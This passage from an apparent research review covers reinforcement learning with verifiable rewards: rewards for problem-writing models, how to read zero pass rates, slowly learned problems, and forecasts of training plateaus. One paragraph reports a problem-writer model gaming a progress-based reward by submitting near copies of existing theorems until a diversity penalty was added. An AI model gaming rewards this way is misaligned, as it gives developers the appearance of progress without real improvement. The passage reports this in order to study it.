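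Showing the writer the unsolved theorems mattered more. A writer that never saw them, and whose reward depended only on the pass rate, produced many difficult problems, but the prover did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. With both the theorems and the Guide, the prover eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, though it also ran for about twice as long. This supports the third view more directly than *MagicBeanStalk* does, because no stronger model wrote the stepping-stone problems.

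Variety can also come from the prompt. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) varies the reference problems in the prompt so that the model doesn't keep generating optimization problems of one form, such as linear programs with three constraints. In the same system, a reward for informative structure did better than one based on pass rate.

Even with a good reward, the problems still need to be checked. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model wrote programs and learned to predict their output. When the researchers removed the gate that controls which problems enter training, the loop collapsed and never recovered with any of the rewards they tried.

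### When the supply stops growing

One way to keep the writer from collapsing is not to train it. Bailey and colleagues tried this, and it beat ordinary reinforcement learning. But as the prover mastered what the fixed writer tended to produce, few useful problems were left, and the loop became little more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems.

Schröder saw the supply shrink in the experiment before his successful one. The models mispredicted 89% of their own programs in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the third, when two of the four runs stopped improving. For the next experiment, he asked for more new programs each round and restarted training from the original model. The share of mispredicted programs still fell, to about half by the third round. The pool kept growing mainly because the model wrote more programs, so the experiment doesn't show that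 the model learned to write harder ones.

The solver can also cut off the supply of useful problems. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with a group-based method similar to GRPO, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. Pass rates then clustered at 0 and 1, so almost every new theorem earned a reward of zero and the writer stopped learning.

### Reward by pass rate or by progress

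Measured progress is closer to what a developer wants, but measuring it takes a lot of compute and gives a coarse reward. SOAR has to train the student several times for each set of 64 problems, and every problem in the set gets the same reward, including the useless ones. With 64 test problems, one extra success changes the score by 1.6 points, which is more than the average gain needed to replace the student.

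*CompassPlay* (2026) compares both rewards with an estimate of progress that takes less compute. For each new problem, the researchers compute the direction in which training on its correct solution would move the model's weights. They do the same for a small set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. A small step in a matching direction should also improve the model on the reference problems, so the researchers don't need trial training.

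They tested all three rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote and solved its own programming problems. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Reward for the problem writer | Programming | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.6% | 40.5% | 0 |
| Pass rate | 57.6% | 47.9% | 71 |
| Measured progress, as in SOAR | 42.2% | 33.2% | 109 |
| Matching direction | 59.2% | 50.6% | 95 |

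The result for measured progress is only weak evidence against Sundaram and colleagues' finding that rewarding progress works better than rewarding pass rate. *CompassPlay* had to rebuild SOAR without its code, departed from the original in five ways and ran it once, for only 20 rounds. SOAR's designers also meant it for problems on which ordinary training stalls, and ordinary training did not stall here. The comparison is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of whether progress is the right thing to reward.

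The matching-direction reward's lead over the pass-rate reward is also smaller than it looks. When both runs used 69 GPU-hours, the lead was 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 points in mathematics. The matching-direction reward also used information about mathematics that the pass-rate reward did not have, because its reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions.

A writer can also exploit an estimate of progress. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the reference for each new theorem was the proof of an existing theorem in the writer's prompt. Copying the existing theorem was the surest way to match the direction of its proof, and by round 75, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how different the new theorem was, and copying almost disappeared. After 150 rounds, the prover had solved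 2,031 of 3,323 theorems with the corrected reward and 2,010 with the pass-rate reward, in one run each. With the corrected reward, it reached 2,010 in 40% fewer GPU-hours than with the pass-rate reward.

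## What a score of zero shows, and whether one success is enough

Much of the evidence for all three views starts with problems that a model failed in all of 32, 128 or 256 attempts. If the model solves some of them after training, it may have gained a new ability, or the first test may have missed a rare success. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Many of the remedies aim to produce a first success, on the assumption that learning will follow, but an occasional success does not guarantee learning.

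### How small a pass rate a test can miss

A model with pass rate p on a problem fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest pass rate that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest pass rate compatible with the result | Chance of this result if the pass rate is 1% |
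|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 72% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.003% |

So 128 failures leave room for a pass rate of up to 2.3%.

Selecting problems because the model scored zero on them makes this worse. Suppose a collection contains 50 problems that a model can't solve and 100 that it solves 1% of the time. After 128 attempts at each, the model would still have no successes on about 28 of the 100, so the "unsolvable" set would contain about 78 problems. With another 128 attempts at each, the same untrained model would solve about 20 of them. A researcher who retested only the trained model could mistake those 20 for new abilities. The untrained model in the SOAR experiments solved 7.5% of such MATH problems when tested again, and Strozzi traced the apparent zeros on some kinds of string task to samples that were too small.

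*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that a trained agent solved problems beyond the base agent's ability "at any sampling budget". But its curves stop at 64 attempts, and a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a pass rate of up to 4.6%. Claims that a model can never solve a problem have the same weakness. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids it by comparing what models can solve given a large but finite amount of compute.

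### Attempts in a test and attempts in training

Training can find successes that a test misses because it usually involves far more attempts. Sun and colleagues' model went from 0% at pass@128 to solving a whole family of Manufactoria puzzles. It made about 346,000 attempts in the roughly 450 updates before its sudden jump, or about 470 on each of the 742 training problems.

The zero in that experiment is stronger evidence than a zero on one problem, because the model failed on the whole family. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average pass rate below about 0.023%. But a rate of 0.023% would produce about 80 successes in 346,000 attempts. Plain GRPO made no progress on these puzzles, so any successes were probably too rare to learn from until the partial-credit warm-up made them more common.

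A problem sometimes gets fewer attempts in training than in a test. In the runs for *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, each problem came up about seven times with eight attempts each time, or about 56 attempts in total. There were 218 hard problems on which the model never earned a reward in at least one of five runs. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. So when the model never earns a reward on a problem in training, it may just have had too few attempts.

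### Gains that disappear on a second test

Chance can make one model appear to solve problems that another can't. Suppose two identical models each have a 10% chance of solving any problem on a given attempt, and each gets eight attempts per problem. On about a quarter of the problems, the first model will succeed at least once and the second never will. On another quarter, the reverse will happen.

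*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) corrected for this by subtracting the reverse cases, in which only the starting model solved the problem. The study compared 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. After the subtraction, problems that only the trained model solved added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its base model had answered wrongly eight times. Only about five of these gains (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

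The physics set that Yang mainly used included only problems that another untrained model could sometimes solve, which limited how much new ability could appear. One of the other sets had no such filter, and the gain there was small too.

A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The base models scored 44% on these problems, and the trained models scored 68%. When the base models could use 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%. A fair test therefore has to give the base model enough tokens to finish, as well as enough attempts.

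### Problems that stay hard after a success

The reverse case is a problem that a model sometimes solves but does not get better at. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) looked for such problems in GRPO runs on three small models. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts when the model's validation score stopped rising.

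They trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if the result was the same in all three runs. The "never rewarded" row includes any problem that earned no reward in at least one run.

| Hard problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewarded | 47.2% | 37.7% | 23.5% |
| Unlearnable | 16.7% | 21.9% | 30.2% |
| Learned | 14.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

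The percentages are shares of each model's hard problems. They don't add up to 100% because the remaining problems got different labels in different runs. For Qwen2.5-3B, almost half of the hard problems earned no reward in at least one run, which fits the explanation based on uniform groups. But among the problems that earned rewards and got consistent labels, more than half were unlearnable.

Chen and colleagues tested whether successes were too rare and whether the algorithm suppressed them. They also tried several other repairs, mostly on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

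| Attempted repair | Result on the unlearnable problems |
|---|---|
| Replay: one right and seven wrong attempts at every problem, reusing old successes where necessary | Still far behind the learned problems |
| Groups of 64 attempts, training on these problems alone | No meaningful rise in reward |
| Looser clipping, which lets one update raise an attempt's probability further | No change |
| No KL penalty | No change |
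| Fine-tuning on correct solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-7B | Little improvement, though other problems improved |
| Similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5 | Slight rise late in training, probably from overfitting |
| Training on the other problems first | No benefit |

Replay tests most directly whether successes were too rare, because it gave every problem the same mix of right and wrong attempts. The fine-tuning result is more surprising, because a model trained on written solutions doesn't need a success of its own to learn from. But that training set had only 800 solutions, a quarter of them to unlearnable problems, so a larger one might have worked better. The model learned GPT-5's subproblems easily but still couldn't solve the original problems, much as Qu's models mastered single operations without learning to combine them.

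### Why a success may teach so little

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the model's correct attempts at each problem. If two problems' gradients point in the same direction, practice on one should help with the other, as with the matching directions in *CompassPlay*.

The unlearnable problems had directions unlike those of the other problems, and often unlike those of near copies. One problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies

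x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379².

GPT-5's variants mostly changed the number or the letter, yet the gradient similarity was only 0.30, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between easy problems was above 0.7.

This helps explain why practice on other problems didn't carry over, but not why the model learned so little from its successes on the problem itself. Lucky answers may be part of the reason. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning in attempts with correct answers, it gave lower ratings on unlearnable problems than on learned ones, and the gap grew during training.

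One problem asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, then multiplied that by 1/8 without explanation and got 32, the correct answer. If a model reaches the right answer by luck in 5% of its attempts and by sound reasoning in 1%, five out of six rewards go to faulty reasoning. In longer runs, rewards on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but validation scores fell, perhaps because the model was memorizing answers.

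A model can reach a correct answer by luck in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The correct fraction is 7/22, but a model that wrongly gets 9/20 also answers 29. In another example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

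A solution can contain a mistake without its correct answer being lucky. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained an error but had the right final answer. In 22 of them, the model had repaired the error, or the error didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Counting solutions with errors can therefore greatly overstate how often a model gets the right answer by luck.

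AI judges are also unreliable at telling guesses from sound reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of solutions to test the method Wen and colleagues had used to exclude guesses. The judges accepted almost as many solutions as before, because they responded mainly to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. This weakens Wen and colleagues' evidence that the crossover disappears once guesses are excluded. GPT-5-mini's ratings may also be unreliable, although it was a different judge with different instructions.

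### Slow learning rather than none

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five new training runs and found that "unlearnable" is too strong a word. In the main run, the average reward on the "unlearnable" problems rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 updates, compared with 11.2 points for the learned problems. In separate tests before and after training, with 256 attempts per problem, the average pass rate on the "unlearnable" problems rose by 12 to 13 points in every run, which put it above the 10% cutoff used to define the group.

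The label "unlearnable" is unstable. A problem with a true pass rate of 15% after training has a 27% chance of falling below the cutoff in 32 attempts and being mislabeled. Requiring three runs to agree makes this mistake rarer, but it also excludes many problems that are unlearnable. With the same 292 candidate problems and five runs, one way of combining the labels gave 74 unlearnable problems and another gave 228.

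Part of the gradient difference came from measurement. Hard problems supply fewer correct attempts to average, so their gradients are noisier and look less alike. In the new runs, the gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. With equal numbers of correct attempts, the ratio fell to 1.5. But only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct attempts for that comparison, so it may understate the difference for the rest.

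Some problems are still learned slowly after these corrections. The unlearnable problems produced mixed groups less often than the learned ones, but 35 of the 156 produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learned problem and still improved slowly. The new runs used only one very small model and a much shorter limit on answer length, so they don't show how larger models would behave.

Chen and colleagues think the cause is how the model represents these problems before reinforcement learning. They compared Llama-3.2-3B with two versions that had gone through mid-training, which is further training on a large body of text before reinforcement learning. In both mid-trained versions, gradients on hard problems were more similar to those on other problems than in the original. This suggests that practice would transfer better, but they measured only the gradients, not whether the hard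 problems became learnable.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They found that reinforcement learning changed four released models so little that a linear approximation around the starting weights predicted the trained models' outputs well. The same approximation failed badly for two models fine-tuned on written solutions. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly reuses features the model already has, which works for familiar problems but slows learning where those features fit poorly.

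They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard MATH problems. The training reward barely rose, but pass@128 on OlympiadBench went from 68.8% to 69.9%, whereas training on the whole set lowered it to 67.9%. When they continued training on the hard problems, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easier ones. But pass@128 kept rising on problems that the base model had never solved in testing. Retesting alone would produce some successes on those problems, but not a steady rise. A small gain in reward can therefore accompany a real gain in the range of problems the model can solve, and forgetting can hide that gain in the overall score.

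When a method learns only from marks on the model's own attempts, a problem can provide a direct signal only if its pass rate is above zero. A pass rate above zero is not enough for the model to learn the problem, at least within the length of these runs. The successes also have to contain reasoning the model can build on.

### A test that could separate the views

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) come closest to a decisive test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which fixed rules replace strings of letters with single letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter. It earned a reward only if its output had the right format and ended in that letter. Because the researchers wrote all the rules, a program could check every step.

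The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens. The two hardest levels had 16 problems each, and the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at every problem. Those 32,768 failures put its average pass rate below about 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts because it had learned valid shortcuts that combine several rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. Success-filtered training also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid.

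This is strong evidence that right-or-wrong marks can teach a model procedures it almost never used before. But the base model might have solved the same problems if it had been allowed more tokens, so training may have taught it to solve them in fewer. Training also included easier problems of the same kind. The researchers found a similar pattern when Qwen3-4B simplified Boolean circuits, but neither result shows what would happen with ordinary mathematics.

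A decisive test on ordinary problems would need several safeguards:

- **A hard set chosen in advance.** Researchers would select the problems from one batch of base-model attempts and measure the pass rates on a new batch, so that unlucky zeros don't count as later gains.
- **A very large number of base-model attempts.** With 10,000 failures on a problem, the pass rate is probably below 0.03%. Both models would need enough tokens to finish.
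- **Checks on the reasoning.** Formal proofs would be best, because a computer can check every step. For other problems, people would have to read a sample of the successful solutions.
- **A control for related training problems.** Researchers would remove near copies of the hard problems from the training data, then compare runs with and without matched stepping-stone problems. A third run would provide hints on half of the hard set, and all three would be tested without hints on the other half.

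The table shows what each view predicts for the hard problems that the base model failed in all 10,000 attempts.

| Training run | The loop only sharpens | The frontier moves by itself | Hard problems need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set of problems without near copies | No gain | Gain | Little or no gain |
| The same set plus matched stepping-stone problems | No gain | Larger gain | Gain |
| The same set plus hints on half of the hard problems | Gain only if the hints bring in outside knowledge | Gain | Gain |

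A problem should count as a gain only if the trained model solves it regularly, for example in at least one attempt out of eight, and does so again in a second test. One success in another 10,000 attempts wouldn't show which view is right.

The base-model measurements would require two million attempts for 200 problems, about nine times as many as Beliaev's entire training budget could have covered. Researchers could reduce that number by dropping a problem as soon as the base model solves it, since only the problems with no successes need all 10,000 attempts.

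## Can a plateau be forecast?

Running two million test attempts for every model is too expensive, but developers still have to decide whether more training is worth its cost. Early results from a stable run usually predict the gain from the next doubling of compute well, but they predict the final ceiling poorly, because a run that will soon level off can look the same for a long time as one that will keep climbing.

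### An illustrative forecast

A toy calculation shows what a plateau depends on. It is an illustration, not a published model. Suppose that ability, in the Rasch sense, is the only thing training changes, and that training moves it in the direction that raises the total pass rate. The slope of each pass rate with respect to ability is p(1 − p), so

speed of change in ability = r × (sum of p(1 − p) over the training problems).

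The constant r sets the learning speed. With r = 0.04, 100 problems with a 50% pass rate raise ability by one unit per round.

Take a fixed set of N problems, all of difficulty 0. Once the model has nearly mastered them, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−ability). Solving the equation then gives

ability ≈ log(r × N × rounds).

Ten times as much training always adds about 2.3 units of ability, whether from 10 rounds to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Ability never stops rising, but each further unit takes 2.7 times as much training as the one before.

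Now suppose every problem is g units above the model's ability. The number of rounds until the pass rate reaches 50% is

(e^g − e^(−g) + 2g)/(r × N).

When the gap g is wide, the e^g term dominates, so widening the gap by three units multiplies the wait by about 20, and widening it by ten multiplies the wait by about 22,000.

Finally, suppose problems are spread evenly over an endless range of difficulty. As ability rises, some problems become too easy and an equal number of harder ones come within range. The area under the p(1 − p) curve is 1, because p climbs from 0 to 1, so the sum always equals the number of problems per unit of difficulty. Ability then rises at a constant speed and never plateaus.

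Each model in the table starts at ability 0. The first three sets contain 100 problems each, and the last two have 10 problems per unit of difficulty.

| Training set | After 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at difficulty 0 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| All at difficulty 3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| All at difficulty 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Continuous supply, no upper end | 0.4 | 4.0 | 40 | 400 |
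| Continuous supply up to difficulty 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

The set at difficulty 3 takes 6.5 rounds to reach a pass rate of 50%, and the set at difficulty 10 takes about 5,500. The set at difficulty 0 is ahead of the continuous supply for the first eight rounds, so a developer who compared the two after five rounds would choose the wrong one. The last two rows match through round 10, so a developer could not tell from the ability scores up to that point that one supply will run out.

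The table also doesn't show the extra compute that a continuous supply of new problems requires. In the sum, the model practices on every problem in every round, so each round takes more compute as the set grows, unless the developer drops problems the model has mastered.

Huang and colleagues, whose multiplication experiments showed the same contrast, proved a related result for a simplified model. When each level of difficulty is only moderately harder than the last, the model starts to succeed on one level while the level below still provides a strong training signal, which they call a relay. When each level is much harder than the last, the relay fails and training goes through long plateaus.

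### What a single ability scale leaves out

The toy forecast is too optimistic about how easily a model crosses gaps in difficulty. With 100 problems at difficulty 0 and another 100 at difficulty 10, ability climbs from 0 to 10 in about 63 rounds, compared with 5,500 without the easier set, because the model keeps gaining a little even from problems it has nearly mastered. Training for 1,000 rounds on the difficulty-0 problems alone would raise its pass rate from 0.005% to 15% on a difficulty-10 problem it had never practiced. Real practice on easy problems rarely carries over this well, as Qu found with single-operation models.

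One fix is to track several skills. *FADE* (2026) does this during RLVR using a version of item response theory with several ability dimensions. It treats skills as changing quickly and each problem's difficulty as fixed. In this framework, a model could plateau on one skill while improving on another.

Forecasts that use more dimensions still have limits. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that problems in the same pass-rate band can affect training very differently, and that the model improves only slowly on some problems even after it has solved them.

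The toy forecast also assumes that ability never falls, but real models forget. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints from one run and counts the validation problems solved only by the later checkpoint and those solved only by the earlier one. The model keeps learning to solve new problems throughout training. Early on, gains outnumber losses, but losses later catch up and the score stalls. On a chart, this looks like a plateau caused by a shortage of useful problems, but adding harder problems might not help.

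### A lower threshold and an upper limit

The task-centric theory of Liu and colleagues covers success-filtered self-training. Let x be the model's average pass rate and n the number of questions per round. With one attempt at each question, the model collects about nx accepted solutions. The statistical error from learning on a sample shrinks with the square root of the sample's size. Leaving out a small correction for luck in how many attempts pass, the next round's average pass rate is, with high probability, at least

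F(x) = 1 − γ − K/√(nx).

Here γ is the small share of questions whose pass rates may lag far behind the average, and K is a constant that grows with the number of models the fine-tuning could produce. Applying F repeatedly gives a guarantee for later rounds.

If γ = 0 and K/√n = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, a model that starts at 20% has a guarantee of 33% after one round, then 48%, 57% and 60%, levelling off at 62%. A model that starts at 10% has a guarantee of only 5% after one round and none after two. The threshold between these outcomes is 11.5%. With four times as many questions, the threshold falls to 2.4% and the guarantee levels off at 84%.

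Unlike the plateau in the toy forecast, this one occurs because the model learns from a limited number of solutions. With unlimited solutions, the formula would guarantee near-perfect results after a single round. Liu and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, which is why they analyze finite samples. The formula gives a guarantee rather than a prediction, so a model below the threshold may still improve. K is also hard to know in advance.

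The experiments broadly fit the theory. The table shows accuracy over three rounds on GSM8K and on easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a computer-generated dataset.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepMind Mathematics | 18.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 38.6% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 43.8% |
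| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The same small Llama model did not improve from a starting score of 3% but nearly doubled its score when it started at 19%. The large Qwen model improved on the hard test and declined slightly on the one it had almost mastered. The number of questions also mattered, as predicted. Over three rounds on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions per round and rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Three rounds are too few to locate an upper limit.

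Liu and colleagues also ask when it helps to go from easy to hard, with one difficulty level per round, instead of drawing on all levels every round. Their theory gives the staged order a better guarantee when the following conditions hold:

- The starting model is neither too weak nor too strong for the questions.
- Each round has enough questions. In a test with shortest-path puzzles, the staged order usually began to win at somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.
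- Neighboring levels differ moderately in difficulty. If they are too similar, the order hardly matters, and if they are too far apart, the model isn't ready for the next level.
- The difficulty ratio between neighboring levels stays fairly stable as the model changes.

The researchers tested the condition on spacing with Qwen3-8B on ten types of question, blending the staged order with the uniform mixture in different proportions. A partial blend was best for nine of the ten. On one type of arithmetic question, a blend that was 80% staged beat the uniform mixture by 17.1 points, and the fully staged order beat it by 10.6. On finding the nearest integer root, the fully staged order was 6.6 points worse than the uniform mixture. Several of the other differences were within the noise, and the researchers left out question types on which the order made little difference.

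### When the model is its own judge

Some self-training loops have no outside verifier, so the model judges its own attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain this way. Suppose a model makes five attempts and three are right (60%). It accepts three of the five, and two of those are right (66.7%). The difference of 6.7 points is the generation-verification gap, which is roughly what the model can gain by training on the attempts it accepts.

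For Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. It closed about as fast for large models as for small ones, so larger models did not benefit from more rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k, as in many of the RLVR runs used to support the sharpening view.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned a similar idea into a forecast. They measure the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers (the solver) and about the best answers it picks from several attempts (the verifier). The gap G is the difference between the two. They assume that the gap drives improvement in both, that the solver improves faster, and that the driving force is roughly linear in G. The gap then approaches a limit exponentially:

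G(t) = G_limit + (G_start − G_limit) × e^(−λt).

In one of their fits, λ was 0.244 per round, so the remaining distance halved about every 2.8 rounds. They propose fitting the curve to the first few rounds and using it to decide when to stop.

The curves fit ten rounds of data from a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is limited evidence that a plateau can be forecast, because many curves that flatten out would fit ten points well, and fitting a whole run doesn't test a forecast made from its early rounds. The curves also track uncertainty, and a language model can become more certain of wrong answers. Accuracy did rise in these runs, though, from 30% to 45% on MATH training problems.

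Neither result applies directly to RLVR. A model that judges itself stops learning when its judgments no longer separate its good attempts from its bad ones, but an answer checker stays equally accurate throughout training. With a perfect verifier and k attempts per problem, the generation-verification gap is pass@k minus pass@1. This gap closes only when the model either always or never solves each problem, so that all attempts at the same problem get the same reward.

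### S-shaped compute curves

For RLVR itself, the most thorough attempt at forecasting comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours fitting one curve to many training runs:

score = R + (A − R)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the compute used so far, R the starting score and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice M and 94% at four times M. In the toy forecast, the failure rate on a fixed set falls in proportion to 1/C, which matches the late part of this curve when B = 1 and A = 100%. Khatri and colleagues found steeper curves and a much lower ceiling. B was about 2 for their best recipe.

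They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out an unstable stretch at the start, and the results over the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. A larger model with 16 expert subnetworks also stayed on its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. From three repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, on a scale from 0 to 1.

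The ceiling depends on the whole training recipe, not just the base model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it, as did dropping uniform groups from the loss calculation and permanently removing problems once their pass rate reached 90%. However, when the researchers reversed such choices one at a time in the final recipe, most affected speed more than the ceiling. A fitted ceiling is therefore a forecast for one recipe on one collection of problems, and a developer can often raise it by changing either.

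The test was also fairly easy, because doubling the compute is a short step on a curve that flattens with the logarithm of compute, and the test problems resembled the training problems. With small batches, the score on these problems kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stalled. The curve also shows only the average pass rate, so it can't settle the dispute over sharpening.

Later studies found S-curves useful for forecasting over similar distances. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours of 12-hour learning runs predicted the rest for five models. Averaging the scores over 134 tasks smoothed out sudden jumps on single tasks. Bailey and colleagues refitted their theorem-proving curves without the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and the estimated ceiling stayed within about 1.1% of the original. They still treat curve fitting as a supplement to long runs,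 since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

Predicting whether a plateau will come at all is harder. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 updates of RLVR on Qwen3-14B. Both fits had an average R² above 0.99 and were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to update 350, almost doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that added programming problems leveled off as the S-curve predicted. The early scores did not show whether a run would level off. Predictions were also more reliable for mathematics and for averages across tests than for programming and planning.

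The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were also too short to determine a ceiling, so the paper gave up estimating one. It notes that a slope measured very early or very late is misleadingly small, because an S-curve is flat at both ends. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used the video game Craftax instead of a language model, argues that no such scaling law holds for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

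The toy forecast shows no plateau as long as the model keeps getting harder problems, but that prediction may also be wrong. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) moved small models to a harder stage each time they reached 98% on the current one. As its title indicates, progress had a limit. The models had to look many steps ahead without writing the steps down, so the limit may come from the network's size or structure rather than the supply of problems.

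All these curves describe single runs, and developers change their data between runs. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argued that better training environments had already driven much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. If so, a steady supply of new environments would keep progress on trend rather than speed it up, and a plateau in one run would be weak evidence about the next generation of models.

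### Rise followed by collapse

An S-curve can flatten but can't turn down, so it can't forecast a decline in performance. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes such a decline in a run on Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained on competitive programming problems with a right-or-wrong reward and plain policy gradient. Its pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200, although the problems and the reward stayed the same throughout. Any S-curve fitted to the first 50 updates would have forecast a high plateau.

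That run used a single random seed, but the pattern recurred in shorter runs. Lin trained models in chains of ten campaigns with 20 updates each, using several seeds. At 7 billion parameters, pass@1 at the end of the chain averaged 11.8% with plain policy gradient and 20.7% with GRPO. GRPO carried more of the gain from one campaign to the next, but under both methods the score dropped about 17 points from its peak within a typical campaign.

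The plain method rose to 22.2% when each campaign stopped soon after where the previous one had peaked and training continued from the best checkpoint. Combining this rule with GRPO gave 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in its last campaign. Lin attributes the collapses to the model settling on a narrow set of habits that had earned rewards. Penalties that kept the weights near their earlier values did not prevent the collapses.

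Khatri and colleagues also saw some recipes become unstable as training went on, and they claim predictability only for stable ones. So the forecast works best for runs already known to be stable, and a smooth start isn't enough to show that a run is stable.

### A plateau in the test

Sometimes the score stops rising because the test no longer shows what to fix. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) studies a loop in which an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 looks for weaknesses in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, makes or downloads training data to address them, fine-tunes the model and tests it again. Progress stalled when the agent saw only results from one benchmark.

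The researchers then let the agent change what it looked at whenever the gain per unit of new data stayed below a threshold for several rounds. It first broke the score down by type of failure, then added harder questions, then related tasks. The breakdown showed, for example, that badly formatted training data was making answers so long that they got cut off. The benchmark that defined success stayed the same. Across eight benchmarks, each with its own loop, the average score rose from 66.4 to 73.7 with a comparable amount of added data.

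Both averages use the best checkpoint for each benchmark, which inflates both, but the new approach scored higher on all eight. This suggests that not every plateau is a limit of the model. It doesn't show that a model can learn more from right-or-wrong marks than the theory allows, because the agent could also add new data with written answers.

### A forecasting procedure

A developer can combine these results into a forecast that also points to the likely cause of a plateau.

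1. **Measure the distribution of pass rates before training.** The average alone can mislead, because 50% could mean a set that is half always solved and half never solved. Plotting the problems by log-odds also shows any gap between those the model sometimes solves and those it never does, though the width of the gap is uncertain when the hard side consists of zeros.

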